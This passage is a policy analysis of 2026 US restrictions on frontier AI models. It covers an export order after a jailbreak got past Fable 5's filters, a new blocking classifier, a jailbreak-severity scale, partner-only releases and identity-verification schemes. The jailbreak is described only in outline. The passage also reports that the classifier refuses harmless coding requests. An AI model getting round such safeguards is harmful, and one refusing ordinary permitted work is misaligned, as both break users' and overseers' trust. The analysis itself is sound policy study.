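The administration saw the stakes differently. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's full capabilities. By his account, the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

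The government's strongest argument is that Fable 5 was the Mythos model behind a set of filters, so a hole in the filters might expose capabilities that no other public model had. This argument does not depend on the particular flaws that Amazon found. GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs, but it had nothing comparable behind its own filters. Anthropic itself had warned that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous help. Officials who heard on Thursday night that the safeguards had failed in one place could not know by Friday how far the failure went, and nobody could recall any attack tool the model wrote in the meantime.

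That is a good argument for acting quickly, but it concerns what someone might find next. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no capability specific to Mythos. Stamos made a similar point in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel and ask for all its security bugs, and that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

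Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of Commerce. The failure of the old safeguards had prompted the order, yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the company's account of an official view, so it needs some caution.

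The two sides also disagree about Anthropic's conduct. An official blamed the company's "recklessness", and a person familiar with the government's thinking said the company could have avoided everything by fixing the flaw or pausing access. Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute ultimatum that came without details. Both may be partly right, since the company seems to have been confident that the finding was minor, and officials seem to have shared little of their evidence. A developer's reluctance to act may justify an order to fix its model, but it is not evidence about the model's users.

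### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8.

The figure applies to one known technique and does not show how well Fable 5 resists others. A high block rate per request is also less reassuring against someone who can keep trying, even though Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. If one attempt in a hundred got through and every attempt were independent, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, so the actual chance could differ.

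The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more. It had already set Fable's filters to refuse many requests that were probably safe. A programmer in Leeds may therefore find that Fable 5 refuses to help with an ordinary bug, though she can still use it for other work. That is a much smaller burden than losing the model altogether.

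Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models but gave no details, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Customers therefore cannot tell how much the government's decision depended on the new classifier and how much on the promises.

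### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. After the models returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Project Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

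Assessors would score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools that are already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

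If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for example, no quick fix exists. Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could would have been serious then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

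Based on Anthropic's own test results, Amazon's technique would probably be rated CJS-0. Anthropic drafted the scale just after the dispute and has an obvious interest in that result, but measuring what a jailbreak adds is still sensible, because restricting one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from another. However, since the scale compares each jailbreak with the help already available elsewhere, scores can stay low while the overall danger grows. If ten public models can all help someone break into a hospital, a jailbreak of an eleventh scores zero, though the hospital is in more danger than it was before those models were released. The scale can help a government decide whether to restrict a particular model, but not whether the overall level of risk is acceptable.

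With a published scale, a government could also commit to acting only when independent testers confirm a certain level, and to stopping when a fix brings the rating back down. In June, neither Anthropic nor its users had such a threshold to refer to.

### Nationality as a sign of danger

Nationality is somewhat relevant to the stated aim of the regulation that Lutnick cited. Russian military intelligence employs mostly Russians, and a state can put pressure on its citizens abroad. American police can arrest someone who misuses a model in Ohio but not someone who does so in St Petersburg, so there may also be a practical case for stopping the second person in advance.

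The enforcement argument supports a rule based on location, though, because a Spanish student in Ohio is as easy to arrest as her American classmate. Anthropic was already keeping its models from hostile states, so the order mainly added people from allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. The jailbreak worked equally well for users of any nationality, but the order did not cover American criminals, and a foreign agent could have borrowed or bought an American's account.

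The EU's Court of Justice objected to a similar mismatch in *Huber*, the case about Germany's database of residents from other EU countries. Export law, by contrast, treats a foreigner's access as the event to control. This works reasonably well for missile parts, which an exporter sells to a few known buyers, but badly for a service with a huge number of users, most of whom have no connection with any army.

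The order also barred people who could have reduced the danger. Rozenshtein pointed out that export controls on a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it, since many of Anthropic's staff are foreign. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before release, but the order as written barred its British staff from using the model to look for further flaws. CEPA, a think tank, judged that the shutdown had hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans.

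The government moved away from its nationality test on 26 June. Access to Mythos 5 then depended on the user's employer, which officials could vet, so an Indian engineer could use the model if they worked at a listed organisation but not otherwise. Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, also came back before Fable 5 because its users were few and known. Fable 5 had far more users and needed a better filter before they could return.

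### Milder options

The settlement is good evidence that a less intrusive measure was available, because foreign users regained access once a new filter dealt with the reported technique. But the filter took more than two weeks, and the government could fairly say it needed protection in the meantime.

Anthropic can adjust how cautious its classifiers are, so it could perhaps have used a cruder fix, blocking nearly all security-related work on Fable 5 for two weeks and sending those requests to an older model. This would have annoyed programmers, but everyone else could have kept using the model as usual. It might not have stopped Amazon's technique, because the technique looked so much like ordinary code review. Sacks's account suggests that the government would have accepted a fix on the first day, so Anthropic may be partly to blame for the broader measure.

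For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control covering any model that has them, so that developers would know the threshold before release. The signatories of the open letter wanted something similar, with public consultation, transparent enforcement and time to fix problems, according to Defense One (2026). Days before the letter to the company arrived, Anthropic's Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on a third-party assessment, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

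### Reasons, duration and review

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the government supplied only verbal evidence. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce had good reason to keep the technique secret, since publishing it would have helped attackers, but it could still have described the kind of danger and the remedy it wanted.

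The lack of published reasons also encouraged suspicion about motives. Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the order as proof that his department had been right to drop the company. Officials replied that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went first to a short list of partners approved by the government, which also counts against the theory of a vendetta.

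The order applied "until further notice", the weakest possible time limit, yet it lasted only 18 days, while British police kept renewing their section 44 powers for years despite a firm limit. The American order was probably short because engineers could fix the problem and both sides were under heavy pressure to settle. Sacks said publicly that the restriction should end once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. That sensible condition should have been in the order, where customers and a court could have relied on it.

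Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the order. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, did not need to sign off on an "is informed" letter. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the requirement. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

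Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to set the order aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from its lawyers at Spencer Fane. No judge has decided whether access to a model is an export. A short restriction can easily end before a judge rules on it, so review of a temporary measure has to be available within days. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the president's executive order of 2 June.

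## Early access for selected partners

A developer that fears misuse of a new model can give it to a few organisations first and make everyone else wait. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI did it with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Neither company had to verify the identities of millions of users, because the public could not use these models. Anthropic chose its own partners, while OpenAI gave access only to customers approved by the Trump administration, which was then setting up a programme to help choose partners for later models.

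### Project Glasswing and the head start

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company's tests suggested that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem.

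Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that would use it to repair software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet the company's security requirements. These reasons are sensible, but a regional hospital group might not be able to tell from them whether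 it qualified.

The case for giving selected partners early access is that fixing a flaw takes longer than exploiting it. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, test it and get users to install it. If both receive the model on the same day, the attacker is ahead. Giving it to defenders first helps if they can fix enough flaws before attackers obtain a similar tool. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

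In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, posted on the day of the launch, the independent software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary. The argument also applies to the hospital example, where the AI developer could first give the model to hospitals and the makers of their software instead of checking five million users. But that would protect patients only if those organisations used the time to fix their systems.

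### How many flaws were repaired

Partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Anthropic gave no total for the partners' repairs. The clearest figure comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

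Repairs to open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse, were much slower. Anthropic had itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and told their maintainers about an estimated 530 flaws of high or critical severity. By 22 May the maintainers had patched 75 of them, or 14%. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and it thought some flaws had been patched without an announcement. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of overloaded maintainers. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow its reporting.

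The backlog was still large in the autumn. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The figures cover all severities and include flaws that other Claude models found, so they are not directly comparable with those from May. Some of the reports were only days old. Still, there is little sign of the surge in patches that Anthropic expected. The count does not show how many users have installed the patches.

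In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied, without offering test results, that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks.

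Schneier's complaint about details has more support. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed list of findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, but the list showed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but he also regards AI tools as very useful for finding them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company reduced three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

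The head start seems to work best for companies that repair their own code. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Security, a tool that used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic thought this patching went faster than the open-source work largely because companies were fixing their own software, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. If so, the number of people available to repair flaws may matter more than access to the most powerful model. A restricted release can also add to the danger if it produces a long list of unrepaired flaws that someone could steal.

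The restriction also had no fixed end. Anthropic wanted to wait for much stronger safeguards, and on 2 June it wrote that it did not have them yet and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Fable 5 with filters, so the original partners had nine weeks of access before the public could use a model of this class. On 6 October Anthropic announced that Glasswing members would move into one tier of a programme that security professionals could apply to join.

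### The executive order of 2 June

On the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the government a role in such releases. He had postponed a signing planned for 21 May over concerns that the order would harm American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final order allowed the government up to 30 days with a model. The May draft had allowed up to 90, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

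The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a voluntary process for developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government networks, measures a model's hacking ability with classified tests. If the model scores above a certain threshold, the NSA's director can designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

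The 30-day limit applies only to the period before trusted partners get the model. The order doesn't say how long those partners may have it before the public does. It also doesn't say who qualifies as a partner, how an organisation can apply or how soon it should receive an answer. The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework with developers.

Section 3(c) states that the framework does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that declines to take part does not break the order. But this statement covers only that section and does not stop officials from using other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Another clause states that the order creates no right enforceable against the government, so an organisation left off a list cannot sue under the order.

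Lawyers noticed that the order would probably be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial process it created, including the NSA's tests and a government-run review period. Taft thought participation might become an industry norm. A developer that wants government contracts, or to avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received, has good reason to volunteer.

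### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released its next models before the framework was ready. On 26 June it began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the government asked for the restriction and describes the first customers as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

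News reports described more government control than that wording, which could mean only that OpenAI sent officials a list. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that about 20 customers had been approved so far and that OpenAI had named none of them. Quartz (2026) called the result a "government-curated access list" and noted that it went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

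OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said that a government access process should not become "the long-term default". The company argued that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed because it saw the preview as the surest way to a wider release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a process for later models.

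The evidence of danger was weaker for Sol than for Mythos Preview. In OpenAI's tests, Sol found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore judged Sol to be below the critical level in the company's safety rules. But the government had some reason to want a closer look, because Sol performed about as well as Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws, and OpenAI acknowledged that tests cannot cover every way of combining a model with other tools.

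CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

Both companies spoke of trusted partners, but their releases served different purposes. Anthropic mainly wanted its partners to repair software. Thirteen days is too short for that, since a serious open-source flaw took about two weeks to patch once a maintainer knew of it. That period is more reasonable for OpenAI's purpose, which was to test whether its filters would stop misuse without blocking ordinary work. A small group of customers can help with such a test, but it doesn't require the government to approve each customer.

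Including Terra and Luna in the restriction is also hard to explain. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, its previous model, which customers could already use. But all three new models showed improved hacking skills when they had more time to reason, so officials may have wanted to examine the whole series. Neither they nor OpenAI explained why the two cheaper models could not come out sooner.

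### The trusted-partner programme after July

A week after Sol's public release, the American broadcaster CNBC reported that officials had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. The report, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) concluded from this report that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme.

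The White House denied this. According to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, an official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, that testing is voluntary and that companies decide when and how widely to release a model. The same week, the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which government and industry look for software flaws and coordinate repairs. One of CNBC's sources expected the programme to give the White House a central role in deciding who could test or use new models.

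The two accounts may be closer than they seem, because a company can formally choose its own partners and still drop any that officials dislike, particularly if it has just seen a competitor lose two models under an export order. Calling the arrangement "voluntary" is accurate in that the law doesn't require it, but omits this pressure. Without published records of who proposed, approved or rejected each candidate, outsiders cannot tell how much control officials had.

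Companies that wanted to join were also uncertain. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership was possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme.

Officials finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that they showed it to selected technology companies that month and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. In early September more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by the policy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent a letter asking the White House to release it. Open-source developers especially need to know the rules in advance because they cannot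 take a model back once they have published it.

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary promise to introduce internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a turn away from June's government review towards what Trump called "self-policing". But a voluntary accord cannot repeal an executive order, so the provisions on trusted partners presumably remained in force.

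On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) cover the companies' own controls, not how trusted partners are chosen. An organisation wanting early access to the next restricted model therefore still had no known standard to meet.

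### Who benefits from a closed list

Early access avoids much of the intrusion of screening everyone, because people who are left out don't have to hand over a passport or have their conversations examined. Most of them also lose nothing they already had, unlike the customers whose access to Fable 5 ended in June. The delay affects almost everyone, but the burden on each person is small. A student who waited 13 days for Sol, for example, could keep using an older model.

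The burden is greater for businesses that compete with the chosen partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both large sellers of security products, were among the first to use Mythos Preview, and Anthropic covered much of what it cost partners to use it. A ten-person security firm in Tallinn had to compete with them without the model. Mythos Preview was also good at ordinary programming, so partners could learn to use it for much more than repairing flaws.

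Defenders of Glasswing have a good security argument for giving large organisations early access. Apple, Google and Microsoft maintain software that a huge number of people use, so a single repair by one of them can protect many people who have never heard of Mythos. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect will therefore favour large organisations. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself, funded some of their security work and included the Linux Foundation from the start.

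This answer does not cover software that a small organisation wrote or adapted for itself. A rural hospital may depend on a scheduling program that no Glasswing partner has examined. The June order addresses this problem by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had reached about 200 organisations by June, which is reasonable for a pilot but far too few to meet the need Anthropic described.

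Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to obtain rules that form an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He was not speaking about trusted partners, and there is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI chose partners to protect friends or hurt rivals. But when the criteria are secret, favouritism is hard to detect, and an honest official accused of it would find it equally hard to disprove.

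### The case for government selection

The argument for official involvement is strongest where the government knows something a developer does not. An intelligence agency may have evidence that foreign hackers are inside a company's network but be unable to share it. Giving that company a model that can find thousands of flaws would be a serious mistake. Officials may also know which water or power systems most urgently need help.

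That is a reason to let officials object to particular names, but not to require their approval for every name. If officials had been given only a few days to object, OpenAI could then have automatically admitted everyone else on its list. Officials could record their objections without making the intelligence public, so that an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine the decision.

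Critics were more worried about the lack of rules than about the length of the delay. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who had co-written a bipartisan AI bill, described the process as "No law. No process. No oversight." *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that John Coleman of the free-speech group FIRE feared a future in which a few people control a powerful means of expression without democratic accountability. Coleman's warning seems too strong for a 13-day delay, but it would fit a permanent system in which officials approved each customer of every new model.

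The government can reply that the Sol preview ended quickly and that OpenAI agreed to it. Publishing every detail of the framework could also help attackers or let developers adjust a model to pass the NSA's tests. Those risks are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but not the conditions for becoming a partner. Foreign intelligence services would learn very little if the administration announced that it gives priority to operators of critical infrastructure with certain security controls.

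No public account of Glasswing or the Sol preview describes an appeal for rejected applicants. Private companies can usually refuse customers, and an appeal would have been of little use during a preview that lasted 13 days. An appeal matters more if officials choose the partners and the partner stage lasts for months. A hospital group that Anthropic or the government rejects in April may still be repairing its network without the model in September. It would need to know why it was refused, what it could change and when it could reapply.

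## Identity checks run by OpenAI and Anthropic

A security researcher whom no developer has picked as a partner can still apply for wider access to a model by proving who they are. OpenAI has run such identity checks since April 2025 and Anthropic since April 2026. Most apply only when someone wants a particular capability or when the company has a concern about an account, so they burden far fewer people than the ninety-day check in the hospital example. Neither company's instructions to users give an end date for any of these checks.

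### OpenAI's check on organisations

OpenAI's first scheme covers organisations that use its models through an API, which lets a company build a model into its own software. Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* reported in April 2025 that developers would need a government-issued document to use the most advanced models. OpenAI explained that a "small minority of developers" were deliberately breaking its rules, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations*. Each document could verify only one organisation in any 90 days.

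OpenAI may not have introduced its identity check only to prevent misuse. A developer who objected to the check on OpenAI's forum, in *We need to talk about org verification*, said it was blocking the reasoning model o3, a new image generator and summaries of a model's reasoning. Those summaries pose little danger to the public, but a competitor could use them to train its own model. Forrester, a market research firm, guessed in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that OpenAI wanted to protect its models from theft, as well as to link dangerous prompts to real people. If so, OpenAI would have a reason to keep the check even after a danger to the public had passed.

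By August 2026 OpenAI's check had two parts, a business check and an identity check, which it may require separately or together. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* explains that a business supplies its legal name, address and, on request, a tax or registration number and official documents. OpenAI may compare these with public records and screen the business for risk. For the identity check, a person shows an original physical document with their name, date of birth and portrait, and sometimes takes a selfie. Each person may now verify only one account or organisation. The instructions give no deadline for deleting the documents.

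A start-up that fails OpenAI's identity check keeps its existing access, so its product still works but can't use the newest model. This disadvantage is small at first but grows as competitors adopt newer models. The start-up may never learn why it failed, because OpenAI does not give details of its decisions. OpenAI also does not let staff override a decision, and the start-up can try again or appeal only if its notice offers that option.

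Passing the identity check does not guarantee access. In August 2025 a developer complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that OpenAI refused them without giving a reason after Persona, the outside firm that examines documents for OpenAI, had confirmed their identity. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's explanation that verification is only one part of eligibility. Customers may not realize that OpenAI is also vetting them when they take an identity check.

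### Trusted Access for Cyber

The second scheme began as a pilot on 5 February 2026, with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had trained that model to refuse plainly malicious requests and used safety classifiers to look for suspicious activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that such safeguards also hinder defenders, whose requests can look just like an attacker's. OpenAI therefore offered to relax the safeguards for people who verified their identity.

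The ninety-day check would end access to the model for anyone who did not show a passport. Under Trusted Access, users keep the ordinary model with its ordinary filters by default, and must show an identity document only if they want fewer filters.

In April OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. Members of the highest tier could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without the source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses their most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) defended the shift as fair. The company did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and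 thought clear criteria and automated checks would be less arbitrary than manual decisions.

Persona checks each individual's government document, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported in July that members would also need a physical security key by 1 September. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a thief who steals a verified member's password still cannot log in. OpenAI later moved the deadline to 1 October. By mid-November it also required individuals to have a paid plan, be at least 18 and live in a region where it offers the programme.

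### What approval unlocks

OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak and divides it into Blue and Red. Individuals can apply for Blue. Only businesses and other organisations can apply for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception. At the end of November, OpenAI listed the following access for some of its models:

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
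| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

OpenAI limits the use of GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety rules. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Ordinary customers may still use it with standard safeguards. A Blue member gets fewer refusals only inside a workspace or API organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red.

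This arrangement addresses a concern like the one about the hospital much more precisely than a passport check on five million people would. If one user in 500 wanted help with security testing (an invented share), 10,000 people would have a reason to apply and the rest would notice nothing. But it depends on the filters, because an unverified user who can get past them with a jailbreak, as Amazon's researchers did in one respect with Fable 5, does not need to pass the check.

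Obligations also increase with access. Under its action plan for cybersecurity, described in TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI asks the most trusted users for legal attestations, basic security commitments and cooperation in reporting abuse, and subjects them to monitoring. The company wants to be able to reduce a user's access if it detects abuse. An initial identity check is not enough to prevent abuse, because a person's purposes can change later.

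OpenAI's criteria for the higher tiers are less objective than it promised in its April statement. It considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Like Glasswing's criteria, this last criterion favours large organisations over a lone researcher with a good idea. It also requires OpenAI to judge how useful a person is, which a passport cannot show.

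### Mistakes and dead ends

In August, OpenAI did not allow retries or appeals for people who failed verification for Daybreak. By November, applicants could submit again if the website offered another attempt, but support staff still could not change or explain the result. Refused applicants can keep using ChatGPT with standard safeguards.

OpenAI also removed some Blue members because of a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised, then told them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. A penetration tester in the middle of a contract would have had to explain to a client why the tools had stopped working. Restoring those members provisionally while it rechecked them would have been fairer, unless OpenAI had evidence that particular accounts were dangerous.

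The security key also caused a problem for people with work accounts. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a member since April says their work account could not use the security setting that OpenAI now required. OpenAI's support staff suggested a personal account. The member opened one and passed Persona's check, but the website still showed a message that they could not be verified or were ineligible. OpenAI confirms that the setting is unavailable for accounts that an employer manages, and sends organisations through a separate process, which helps only if the employer applies.

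### Anthropic's document and selfie checks

Anthropic introduced identity checks for its chatbot Claude in April 2026. In *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude*, Help Net Security called Claude the first major chatbot to verify identity with a document and a selfie, and expected the move to be unpopular.

Anthropic may ask for verification when someone tries to use "certain capabilities", during routine checks on the integrity of its platform, or for other safety and compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* does not list the capabilities or describe the behaviour that leads to a check. OpenAI makes similarly open-ended requests of ordinary users to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* rules out exceptions. Some vagueness is reasonable, since a fraudster who knew which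 behaviour led to a check would avoid it. But a developer could keep its fraud signals secret and still publish the list of capabilities, as OpenAI does for Daybreak.

A person needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie with a phone. Someone verifying a business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic decides how to use the data and how long to keep them, but Persona holds the images. Anthropic's staff can look at the images through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, and Anthropic promises not to train models on them.

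Anthropic's published terms for identity-check data changed between April and the end of August. In April, Anthropic allowed Persona to use the data to improve its ability to prevent fraud and required deletion within limits that Anthropic set. At the end of August, the terms referred to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural and limited them to providing and supporting verification and fraud prevention. The sentence about deletion had been removed. Anthropic still said it was responsible for how long the data were kept, but left the details to its privacy policy.

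Anthropic is more lenient than OpenAI about failed attempts. Users can try several times, then ask staff to review their case, and they can appeal a ban through a separate form. But Anthropic's check can have worse consequences. OpenAI usually denies a customer only the feature they wanted, while some Russian users lost their whole Claude account after submitting a passport.

### Whether narrow scope can replace an expiry date

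In June, OpenAI called the partner-only release of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. It has not said that its identity checks are temporary. The closest it has come is a reply in the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, where support staff told a developer that some advanced models might later become available without verification, but gave no date and named no model.

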